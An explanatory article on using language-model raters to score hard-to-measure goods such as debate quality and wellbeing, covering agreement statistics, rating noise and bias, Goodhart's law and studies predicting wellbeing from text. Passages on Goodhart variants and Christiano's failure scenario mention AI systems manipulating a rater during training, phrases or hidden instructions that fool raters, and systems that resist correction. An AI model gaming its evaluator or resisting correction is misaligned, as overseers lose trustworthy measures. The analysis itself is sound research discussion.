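# Using AI judgment to assess goods that resist conventional metrics

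## What an AI rater is and what it is asked to measure

An AI rater is a large language model (LLM) that reads a text and gives it a score or label for some quality, such as how respectful a comment is or how satisfied its writer seems with life. The technical literature calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It developed as a cheap way to compare chatbots. Since 2023, researchers, social media platforms and AI companies have also used it to assess wellbeing, understanding, truthfulness and the quality of public debate, which are important but have no ready measure. It is still unclear whether the scores measure these goods or only something that correlates with them until people start trying to raise the scores.

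### From a comment to a number

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform hosts small-group video calls, gives each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time and transcribes what they say. Suppose a participant in a debate on voting systems says that campaigns in a cousin's city became friendlier after it switched to ranked ballots, so the whole country should switch. A rater could be asked to score, from 1 to 5, how well this comment justifies its claim. Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) put questions of this kind to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*.

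The text being rated is the transcript, including its errors. The rubric, or written criterion for assigning scores, is the single statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point." Along with this statement, the prompt includes the name of the proposal under debate, everything said earlier on the same agenda item, a warning that the input comes from noisy speech recognition, and a note that the model's expertise will help a research study. The model then rates its agreement with the statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and gives a one-sentence reason, in a fixed format that lets a short program extract the number.

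The rubric is short, but its wording can change a comment's score considerably. The cousin's city is an anecdote, so the comment deserves a 4 or a 5 under this criterion. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) offers a codebook for the same quality, with levels from 0 to 3, descended from an index that political scientists built for parliamentary speeches. In that codebook, a conclusion that rests only on an illustration gets a 1, and a 3 requires two separate, complete reasons. The same comment therefore scores near the top of one scale and near the bottom of the other, even when raters apply both correctly. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) later reused the Stanford rubric and prompt to relate discussion quality to changes of opinion, so its findings about "justification" are strictly about the use of examples and anecdotes.

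Extracting a score from the model's written reply can also fail. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check 210 short answers against ten-item checklists, and lost 30 of them because the model's output could not be parsed. Another method uses the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. A researcher with access to them can multiply each score by its probability and add the results. If the model gives 0.3 to "3", 0.6 to "4" and 0.1 to "5", the weighted score is 3.8, whereas the written reply would most often be 4.

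Normally the software draws the reply at random from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model takes the most likely continuation. Above 0, the same comment can get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, so researchers often ask several times and average. Averaging increases reliability, which is how far repeated ratings of the same text agree. According to an old formula from test theory, the mean of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rating. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade plans for a space-mission problem, reports a reliability of 0.75 for one run and 0.94 for the mean of five, as the formula predicts.

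Instead of scoring each comment, a rater can read two side by side and pick the better one. It then doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and 100 comments make 4,950 pairs. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases in which the answer with the lower score wins the direct comparison. It also documents circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

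### The measurability gap

People use AI raters to assess debate quality because they can't measure it directly. In *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained why the lack of a direct measure might matter so much. Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. This kind of trial and error works for any goal whose results can be measured clearly within a short time. It doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because there is no clear result to measure after each attempt. The helper has to understand what would make the outcome good. Easily measured goals have always been easier to pursue than other goals. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this difference, known as the measurability gap, because it can search through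 enormous numbers of possible actions for those that improve the measured quantity.

Some of the post's examples describe these goods in almost the same words. It contrasts persuading people with helping them find out what is true, reducing their feeling of uncertainty with increasing their knowledge, and improving their reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life. Its example of Bob and Alice concerns civic quality. A click can be recorded in a second, but whether a month of reading left someone better informed or better off becomes clear only much later, if at all, and people disagree about what would count as either.

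Institutions that can't directly measure what they care about use measurable proxies instead. Christiano expects these proxies to stop tracking what they stand for when people optimize for them. For example, a police force that must raise the reported sense of security can prevent crime, or it can hide its failures and suppress complaints. He expects people to notice and fix the proxy for a while, until the fixes become too complex for humans to reason about.

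An AI rater might undermine the second step of this argument. If a model can read a conversation and tell help from persuasion, then helping Bob can also be measured quickly, and trial and error works for the hard goal too. On this first answer, AI raters narrow the gap. Carl Shulman makes a similar point in a comment under Christiano's post, arguing that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo things like click-maximizing feeds. The second answer is that the score is one more proxy subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone is rewarded for raising it. Christiano described something close to this in the same thread, imagining systems that do whatever leads to videos that people would rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. The first answer could hold for scores that nobody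 is trying to raise, and the second for scores that somebody is.

### Agreement and what it hides

In psychological measurement, the construct is the quality a score should capture, in this case how well a comment justifies its claim. Validity is how far the score reflects the construct rather than something that accompanies it, such as length or fluent grammar. Nobody can observe the construct directly, so most studies compare the AI rater with a gold label, a single score based on human ratings that they treat as correct. Gelauff and colleagues used the average rating of their human annotators, eight research assistants in all. A criterion, which is an outcome outside the ratings, such as later health or what participants learned, is stronger evidence.

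Sometimes more than one rating of a text is reasonable (rating indeterminacy), and a single gold label can hide that disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers. The official rules don't specify how to grade a correct conclusion that omits the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave 1 or 2. None of the 26 models reproduced the third examiner's reading. The models' close agreement with one another is therefore weak evidence that their reading of the rules is right.

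The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. It misleads badly when one label dominates. Suppose a human and an AI rater each sort 100 comments:

| | AI rater: justified | AI rater: not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: justified | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Human: not justified | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments. But two raters who each said "justified" 94 times at random would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887 of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get beyond that, as a share of how far they could get:

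κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human judged six comments unjustified, and the AI rater flagged one of them. A program that labeled every comment "justified" would have agreed with the human 94% of the time but had a kappa of zero.

The same 90% agreement can also be well above chance. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three graduate students and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers to factual questions into three classes. They agreed on 90% to 93% of the answers, and kappa was between 0.82 and 0.88 because the labels were spread widely enough that chance agreement was a little under half.

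For scores on a scale, researchers mostly report correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a rater who gives every text exactly one point more than the human correlates perfectly with the human but never gives the same score. In Zhu's study, the model's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct ones. But the model credited answers with 10.4% of the points they had missed and denied them only 0.1% of the points they had made, so using its totals to decide which answers pass would pass too many.

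Correlation also falls when the texts are similar in quality. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) found that a rank correlation between clinicians who graded AI-written notes fell from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43 as the notes improved. Its explanation is that the clinicians graded as consistently as before, but the notes differed less.

### The chatbot contests of 2023

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of using one model to grade another, a method several groups had already tried. They wrote 80 two-part questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six chatbots, and asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. When GPT-4 and a human both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans.

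That comparison launched the field, but it makes the method look slightly better than it is. The figures on the first questions fall to 66% and 63% when ties are counted, including verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reran the test with 21 newer models. Agreement without ties was again 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the whole difference to chance agreement. But if the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78. The 66% figure, which includes ties, gives 0.49, within the range they found. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the ties, which the 79% to 85% figures leave out.

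The newer data show clear improvement over two years on items with correct answers, but almost none on matching people's preferences. On MT-Bench, where each label is a person's preference, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) reached a kappa of 0.451 and its GPT-5.4 (2026) reached 0.457. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, the same two models reached 0.31 and 0.61, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88.

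Zheng and colleagues validated a prediction of which answer people like. Under Christiano's division, that is an easily measured goal because a vote settles it immediately. Their result lends little support to scores for wellbeing or civic quality, which need their own validation. The human votes were also not quite independent of the machine's. People who were shown a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to switch in 34%.

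### How steady the scores are

Single scores proved less consistent than the early results implied. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 openly available models rate chatbot answers ten times each at temperature 0.7. The most consistent models gave their most frequent score in 70% to 80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40% to 50%. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found that newer, larger models are more consistent but still often miss the usual thresholds for reliability.

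The scores also bunched together. Good answers often got more than 8 out of 10, but some models gave an average of 7 to 8 to the answers that GPT-4 had rejected. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs and at least as high in 93%, so it tied the two answers in about 43%. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that most answers look strong when judged alone. Scores can also bunch away from the top of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that earlier studies found models avoiding both ends. When scores are this close, a fluctuation of one point is enough to reverse a ranking. Weighting the scores by probability, as described above, removes the fluctuation and most of the ties, and raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points.

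*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated each judgment 50 times with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. About 45% of the variance in single scores was noise, giving each score a margin of error of ±1.2 points on a ten-point scale. In side-by-side comparisons, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict, and a majority vote took 11 runs to have a 95% chance of settling. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

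The 45% looks worse than it is because Yagubyan chose answers that were all good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. With so little real variance between the answers, noise had a larger effect on the figure. Zhu shows the same effect in simulation, where one common reliability coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 only because the texts differed more from one another, while the rater's error rate stayed fixed.

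Much of the noise also depends on the model's settings. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of stray verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only to 7.9%. Norman and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0 and found an average test–retest reliability of 0.94 on MT-Bench across 16 models, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.98. Noise also varies with the subject. When a model graded lists of facts in *ListQA* (2026), 86% to 90% of items got the same score in all five runs, even at temperature 0.7. Yagubyan's judges were consistent on knowledge questions but erratic on writing and reasoning. Debate quality and wellbeing are more like writing and reasoning than like knowledge questions.

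Run-to-run noise is therefore the easier problem to fix, since a lower temperature or a few more runs will reduce it. Neither helps with a rater that is wrong the same way every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that most of its models needed only one run for a dependable score, and that each model erred in its own consistent direction. The steadiest model that Norman and colleagues tested, Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability of 0.99 but also the strongest position bias, with a split between the first and second answer that was 19 points away from even. When a rater compares two texts, a researcher can detect this bias by swapping their order. That check isn't possible when the rater scores one text at a time, and a consistent bias toward long or polished comments can be detected only by comparing the scores with human labels or an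 outcome outside the ratings.

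## Theoretical arguments for and against AI scores as measures

### The case for AI raters

Institutions use crude metrics largely because expert judgment is slow and expensive. A university that can't pay anyone to read every student's essays before and after a philosophy course will use pass rates instead. *We can now gradient descent everything*, a pseudonymous 2026 essay, responds to *The Score*, a book by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen about how simple metrics crowd out richer values. The essay argues that with AI raters, institutions no longer have to simplify a judgment before they use it on a large scale. A dean could ask a model to read the students' work and judge whether they had become more curious and reflective.

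*GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) makes the case more carefully. It describes software that asks OpenAI's GPT models to rate any quality a researcher can describe clearly. A passage by Ulysses S. Grant about the cotton gin, the steamship and the telegraph scored 86 out of 100 for optimism about technology, although it mostly lists inventions and production figures. On more than 1,000 tasks that people had already labeled, the models were generally indistinguishable from human evaluators. The paper estimates that rating 100,000 sermons on ten qualities costs between $43 and $1,083, depending on the model, compared with about $700,000 for human readers. Two of the three authors did the work at OpenAI, which sells the models, but the human labels came from existing research.

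These prices also make faults cheaper to fix. If a platform finds that its rubric gives too much credit for anecdotes, it can rewrite one sentence and rescore 100,000 texts for a few hundred dollars.

The best argument for AI raters is that they could measure goods that institutions' current metrics leave out. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's measured results, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Schools soon use up the easy gains in the two measured subjects, so even a rough or biased measure of the others can be very valuable. Similarly, social media companies rank posts mainly by engagement, such as clicks and replies, which reflects short-term satisfaction. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposes adding model-scored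 democratic values to the ranking to give some weight to longer-term effects on society. It also warns that a model that misinterprets how a particular community talks may miss anti-democratic speech there.

### Quality, bias and noise

A simple model separates a misreading of that kind from the other parts of a score:

score = quality + bias + noise

Noise is the variation between runs, and bias is whatever the rater consistently rewards or punishes apart from quality, such as length or dialect. Bias can distort a ranking only if it differs between texts, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan warn that without a validation sample, researchers can't assess the errors in a model's labels, and that a different model or prompt can then change their estimates dramatically. Asirvatham and colleagues found that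 prompt wording hardly mattered, but they compared prompts with the same meaning.

Despite these errors, picking the top-scored text can still capture most of the available quality. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, that score and quality correlate at 0.8, and that an editor features the top-scored of 100 comments. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected quality is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. That is lower than its score, but still four-fifths of what a perfect rater would have found. If half of the error variance is noise, averaging many runs raises the correlation to 0.88 and the winner's expected quality to 2.2, with bias accounting for the remaining shortfall.

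Under these assumptions, searching more texts always helps. The top-scored of 10,000 comments has an expected quality of 3.1. But this result depends on extreme errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same kind of model and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when errors follow a bell curve. When very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top-scored texts.

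A small change to the editor's problem shows how this can happen. Suppose that one comment in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the rater give it the top score, and that these comments are of average quality. Among 100 comments, there is about a 10% chance that at least one contains the phrase, so the winner's expected quality falls only from 2.0 to 1.8. Among 10,000 comments, usually about ten contain it, so the same rater almost certainly picks one of them, and the winner's expected quality falls to that of an average comment.

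### When writers adapt

So far the texts have stayed the same. Once writers know what the rater rewards, they can change what they write. Suppose that a writer can improve real quality or add features that the rater mistakes for it, such as a confident tone or an extra anecdote. Raising quality by q points costs 2q², and adding f points' worth of features costs f²/2, so quality costs four times as much as the same amount of features. If each point of score is worth 1 to the writer, the best choice is the one that maximizes

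q + f − 2q² − f²/2

The writer keeps improving quality until further improvement would take more effort than the added score is worth, which happens at 4q = 1, or q = 0.25. For features, that point is f = 1. The score rises by 1.25 points, of which 0.25 comes from better quality, so anyone who judges progress by the score will overstate it fivefold.

Quality still improves in this example because work on features doesn't take anything away from work on quality. Often, though, the two compete for the same resources. A speaker with 45 seconds who adds an anecdote, for example, has less time for reasons. The philosopher Sven Neth asks in the forthcoming *Against Proxy Optimization* when such trade-offs make things worse overall. He starts from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the things that matter. Maximizing the proxy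 then drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, since any resources left there could still raise the proxy.

In Neth's example, the value of a world is the sum of two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible world has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty, which is a clear loss if the world started with 3 of each and a slight gain if it started with 2 of each. Neth concludes that maximizing a proxy eventually does harm if some neglected good matters so much that losing it entirely would leave things worse than they are now. Applying the argument requires only ranking states as better or worse, not measuring quality exactly. But the argument is about the long run and gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins.

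An AI rater with a broad rubric should do better here than a click counter because it leaves less out. It seems to avoid a dilemma that Neth poses for all such optimization: a measure broad enough to capture people's values is too complicated to write down, and one that is simple to write down leaves too much out. People can write a short rubric and have the model fill in the rest, but then they can't list what the score includes.

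A rater that reads one text at a time also cannot detect when many texts are alike. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) cites a study of 22 models by Wenger and Kenett. Individually, the models' answers to creativity tasks scored as well as people's, but as a group they were much more alike. A forum could fill up with well-argued comments that all make the same argument, and their scores would stay high. The essay also argues that people first have to reshape an activity so that a metric can measure it, and that the activity then shifts toward what the metric rewards. On a platform that rates transcripts, for example, a speaker's tone of voice does not affect the score.

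### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it is meant to track. They often occur together but have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs whenever someone selects on an imperfect measure, because high scores partly reflect luck or bias. The editor's top comment, for example, is 2.5 standard deviations above average on score but only 2.0 on quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. An editor who knows the correlation should expect a quality of 2.0, but correcting the estimate doesn't change which comment ranks first.

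**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches texts unlike those used to check the rater. Ordinary comments that cite more sources may well be better justified, but a comment with forty citations is probably padding. The rater may have learned a rule that was only roughly right even for ordinary comments, or the relationship itself may change at the extremes, as when a wind gauge becomes unreliable above the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases and checking typical texts does not reveal the change in advance.

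In **causal Goodhart**, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the connection between measure and goal. People who feel well may write more cheerfully, so a rater can use cheerful language to estimate wellbeing. If a journaling app prompts its users to end every entry with something they are grateful for, the scores will rise whether or not anyone feels better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. Informative answers may be longer and better, so a rater may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

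**Adversarial Goodhart** involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Paying commenters by their AI scores would likewise encourage people to game the scores. Some would have reason to do so even without a reward from the platform. A campaign group could put its claims into comments written in the style that the rater overrates. The platform's ranking could then make those claims common among the top comments, even if they were rare on the forum as a whole. Companies that write web pages for AI search systems have a similar motive. AI systems could also manipulate a rater while it trains them. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* weren't capable enough to do this, and the paper cautions that its results may not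 hold for models that are.

### Whether a better rater removes the problem

A better rater makes fewer errors but may still make the worst ones. Suppose developers make the editor's rater a hundred times harder to fool, so that only one comment in 100,000 contains a phrase that fools it. Searching 10,000 comments now carries about a 10% chance of finding such a comment. But searching a million is as risky as searching 10,000 was before the improvement, and AI systems can produce that many comments cheaply.

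Adaptation works similarly. If the rater gives misleading features only half as much credit, the writer adds fewer of them, and the score rises by 0.5 points, half of it real. But if a writing assistant then cuts the effort of adding those features to a quarter, the score again rises by 1.25 points, of which only 0.25 is real. If the assistant also cut the effort of improving real quality to a quarter, half of the gain would be real. So the outcome depends on whether AI reduces the effort of writing well as fast as it reduces the effort of writing that merely looks good to the rater.

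*We can now gradient descent everything* makes a case for AI judgment that is reasonable as long as the judgments are used only to measure. But it also recommends that people optimize their teams, marriages and children's development against those judgments, which is the kind of pressure most likely to expose the AI's mistakes.

Manheim lists ways to make a metric harder to game, and AI raters make some of them much cheaper. An organization can keep its metric secret, vary the weights at random, combine several measures, or choose the metric only after people have acted. An AI rater can routinely rescore a million old comments under a new rubric, which would be unaffordable with human readers. But people may find it unfair to be judged by criteria they couldn't have known, and whoever chooses the criteria afterwards can favor friends. An organization can also limit the pressure on the metric,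 for example by using the score only to filter out the worst comments. None of these methods helps when people disagree about the goal itself, as they often do about what a good debate is.

Neth considers a strategy of stopping optimization of a proxy as soon as the true good begins to fall. This avoids the worst outcomes, but somebody has to notice the fall, and the proxy was used because there was no direct measure of the good. An AI rater can't detect this problem with its own score, so the warning has to come from another source.

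### Objections to Christiano's scenario

Christiano's prediction that easily measured goals will come to dominate has drawn several objections, most of which also bear on AI raters. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a pseudonymous post from the end of the 2010s, argues from history that people try a new tool on everything, quickly notice where it fails, and rarely do much harm along the way. Its example is George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimization problems in the late 1940s and later used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig ruled out vinegar, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he went back to common sense. The post also reports no evidence that Christiano's scenario had begun.

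But Dantzig could see the vinegar and refuse to drink it. Readers of a ranked feed don't see the comments that a biased score has pushed down, and a score that favors polished prose doesn't look absurd. So the precedent is reassuring about errors that are obvious to the people they affect, but much less reassuring about subtle ones.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Christiano's fear doesn't fit the large literature on agents, meaning people hired to act for others. Economists usually model these agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest losses for those who hire them. Hanson's example is a twelve-year-old monarch, who isn't obviously worse off for having cleverer advisers to choose from. By the same logic, a more capable AI rater needn't serve its users worse. Christiano replied that these models also assume a perfectly rational employer,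 and that the child does lose out if a neighboring king also gets cleverer advisers, because competition then forces the child to delegate more and more decisions. The weakness of Hanson's argument, applied to raters, is that people will rely on AI scores most where they can't judge for themselves and are least likely to notice a bias.

One objection is that people will correct bad metrics, as they have before. Christiano agrees that they will for a while, but *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) explains why they might stop. Competitors who keep using a bad metric may win in the short run, and those who profit from it will lobby to keep it. Society may come to depend on the systems that use it, and those systems may eventually resist change. The evidence can also stay ambiguous because all the clear measures are going up, as when a platform's civic-quality score has risen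 for two years.

Clarke's closest precedent is the British colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because the others had them. Trade with the British made the chiefs better off at first, but together they lost much of their control over the future. The analogy fits a whole economy run by AI better than it fits a single rating system, which a company can still switch off.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed with much of this but questioned one of Clarke's examples, the biased algorithms that American police departments use to predict crime. Shah wasn't sure that people would, on reflection, accept more crime and higher costs in order to have only human bias. Clarke conceded the point but added that adopting an algorithm can also entrench it. Similarly, a biased AI score for civic quality may still be better than ranking by clicks, though theory alone can't settle whether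 it is.

### What each kind of study could show

The arguments for and against using AI scores as measures differ mainly on what happens when people or systems optimize for the scores, so the most useful studies optimize for a score and then check the result against something other than that score.

| Kind of study | Would support AI raters | Would support the view that scores are one more proxy |
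|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human ratings | Scores match careful human ratings even when length and polish are misleading | The match comes mostly from length, polish or a bias that humans share |
| Validation against outside outcomes | Scores predict later health or learning | Scores predict human labels but not the outcomes |
| Observation of deployed systems | Scores keep tracking users' wellbeing over time | The relationship weakens as users and companies adapt |
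| Field experiments | Ranking by the score improves outcomes measured separately | The score rises and the outcomes don't |
| Training against an AI rater | Independent judgments of quality rise along with the score | Independent judgments stall or fall while the score rises |
| Audits of content written for AI readers | The changes that raise scores also make the texts more accurate or useful | Cosmetic changes or hidden instructions raise scores |

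A favorable result can also show less than it seems to. A field experiment that reorders existing posts for a few weeks tests selection, since the people who wrote the posts didn't know about the score. To test adaptation, it would have to run long enough for writers to find out. An audit that finds one successful trick proves that a rater has a weakness, but the weakness's practical importance depends on how many writers use the trick and how much they gain.

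## Agreement studies of wellbeing scored from text

Researchers use the phrase "predicting wellbeing" for two tasks. In one, a rater reads what someone wrote or said about their own life, such as "I'm close to my sister again, but I dread Mondays," and estimates how satisfied that person is. In the other, the rater sees only a profile, such as a 52-year-old married woman in Peru who is in fair health and on the third step of the national income ladder, and guesses how satisfied she would say she is. Only the first task gives the rater the person's own account of their life. A profile shows how people in those circumstances tend to answer, so a rater would give the same score to a miserable neighbor who shared them. In both tasks, researchers check the score against self-report, the person's own answers to a questionnaire.

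### Reading what people say about their own lives

The best-known result on the reading task predates AI raters. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022) asked 608 people to describe in their own words how satisfied they were with life and how much harmony they felt in it, then to fill in a standard rating scale for each. BERT, an early language model, converted the answers into lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a regression to predict the ratings from those numbers. For people left out of the training, predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.85 for harmony and 0.80 for life satisfaction.

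Kjell and colleagues treat the reliability of the rating scales, 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the measure, as the upper limit for the correlation between predicted and self-rated wellbeing. Test theory puts the limit at the square root of the reliability, here 0.84 to 0.92, because that is how strongly a perfect reading of someone's true state would correlate with a noisy scale. The predictions were close to this higher limit, but they hardly distinguished harmony from satisfaction. Predicted harmony and predicted satisfaction correlated at 0.96, whereas people's own ratings of the two correlated at 0.85. A model trained specifically on the difference between the two ratings made predictions that correlated with the real difference at only 0.34.

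Later samples gave weaker results for the same kind of method. In *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, Mesquiti, Cosme and colleagues ran three studies in which people spoke or wrote about their life satisfaction and their sense of directing their own lives (autonomy). Predictions from BERT-type models correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.16 to 0.63. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on life satisfaction, at 0.71 and 0.75, but GPT-4 reached only 0.49 on autonomy. GPT-4's scores therefore accounted for 56% of the variance in life satisfaction and 24% of the variance in autonomy.

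*Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) tested twelve openly available models on human-typed transcripts of speech that 111 people in Scotland recorded during the Covid lockdown. Each person talked about a typical day for a minute or two, producing about 150 words. The models scored each speaker on the six dimensions of the Ryff scale, a questionnaire that covers autonomy, purpose in life and other aspects of functioning well. The abstract reports correlations "of up to 0.8 on 80% of the data."

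To get that figure, Loweimi and colleagues left out the recordings where the model's score was furthest from the speaker's own score. They describe these recordings as lower in quality and suggest that some contained too few words to judge. But they selected recordings by error, not by length, which raises almost any correlation. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same average and spread, dropping the fifth with the largest errors raises a correlation of 0.41 to about 0.69, and a correlation of zero to about 0.39. Nobody could apply this filter to new recordings without already knowing the speakers' own scores.

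On all 111 recordings, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached a correlation of 0.44, or 0.41 by rank. The paper also lists a rank correlation of 0.50 for a DeepSeek model, but that model almost certainly produced a usable score for only three speakers. The paper calls the correlation statistically insignificant, which would be impossible with 111 speakers, and the significance values match a sample of three. The DeepSeek model's reported scores also have a minimum of 53, a median of 90, a maximum of 103 and a mean of 82, exactly what three scores of 53, 90 and 103 would give.

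The models also underestimated the speakers' average wellbeing. Speakers' own answers averaged 91.7 out of 126, while the models' averages ranged from 53.7 to 86.2. The lowest, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B, is about 9 out of 21 per dimension, which the prompt defined as low wellbeing. The speakers averaged about 15, the top of the moderate range. Gemma's correlation of 0.38 does not measure this error.

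All these speakers and writers were answering a question about their lives. Most of the text that companies hold, such as posts or conversations with a chatbot, was written for other purposes and is less informative. *Building a Profile of Subjective Well-Being*, an earlier study of Facebook status updates, reports a correlation of 0.36 with life satisfaction. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text* (Bonner, Cho and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the posts of 2,644 full-time workers in the United States by counting word categories and topics, without an LLM. The best correlations were 0.27 for happiness, 0.29 for meaning and 0.21 for psychological richness, which is how varied and interesting someone finds their life. Age, gender, income and education alone gave 0.23, 0.26 and 0.13. Adding the posts to these demographics improved the predictions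 significantly only for richness. An LLM might get more out of the same posts, but it would still have to predict better than demographics alone, a low baseline that many text studies don't report.

### Why pleasant feeling is easier to read than autonomy

Mesquiti and colleagues found that answers about life satisfaction clustered around positive emotion and social themes, while answers about autonomy differed more from person to person. People share a vocabulary for feeling good or bad, so "grateful" and "lonely" mean much the same in anyone's account. Autonomy depends on whether people live as they would have chosen to, and the same words can describe opposite cases. "I took over my father's shop and work sixty hours a week" could come from someone who always wanted the shop or from someone who never had a say. Purpose is similarly hard to read, because a list of activities doesn't reveal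 whether the person sees any point in them.

Noise in the questionnaires may account for part of the gap, because a noisier scale lowers the correlation however accurately GPT-4 scores the text. Suppose GPT-4 scored both qualities equally well, and the life-satisfaction scale had a reliability of 0.84, the highest retest figure that Kjell and colleagues cite for it. The autonomy scale's reliability would then have to be as low as 0.36 to bring the correlation down to 0.49. That would be very low for a standard questionnaire, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

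The Facebook study predicted meaning slightly better than happiness, but this is weak evidence against this account because people's ratings of the two correlated at 0.71 in that sample. Once Bonner and colleagues separated out a general tendency to describe one's life positively, almost nothing specific to meaning was left in the meaning scale. The topics that went with meaning, such as family, gratitude and celebrations, also went with happiness. A program can therefore do well on a questionnaire about meaning by detecting positive tone alone. A better test would include many people whose levels of meaning and happiness differ, such as contented people with little control over their lives, or new parents who are exhausted but sure of their purpose.

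### Guessing wellbeing from a profile

The largest early test of the guessing task used the World Values Survey, a survey of social attitudes. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models the profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked how each person had rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. The profiles included attitudes as well as facts such as income and health. In the preprint, the models missed by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regressions. The largest gap between a model and the regressions, 0.43 points, is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married.

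The regressions had an advantage because they were trained on other respondents' life-satisfaction ratings and the language models were not. The comparison is therefore a harsh test of the language models, but it is fair for a government that already has survey data. Such a government would do better with a regression.

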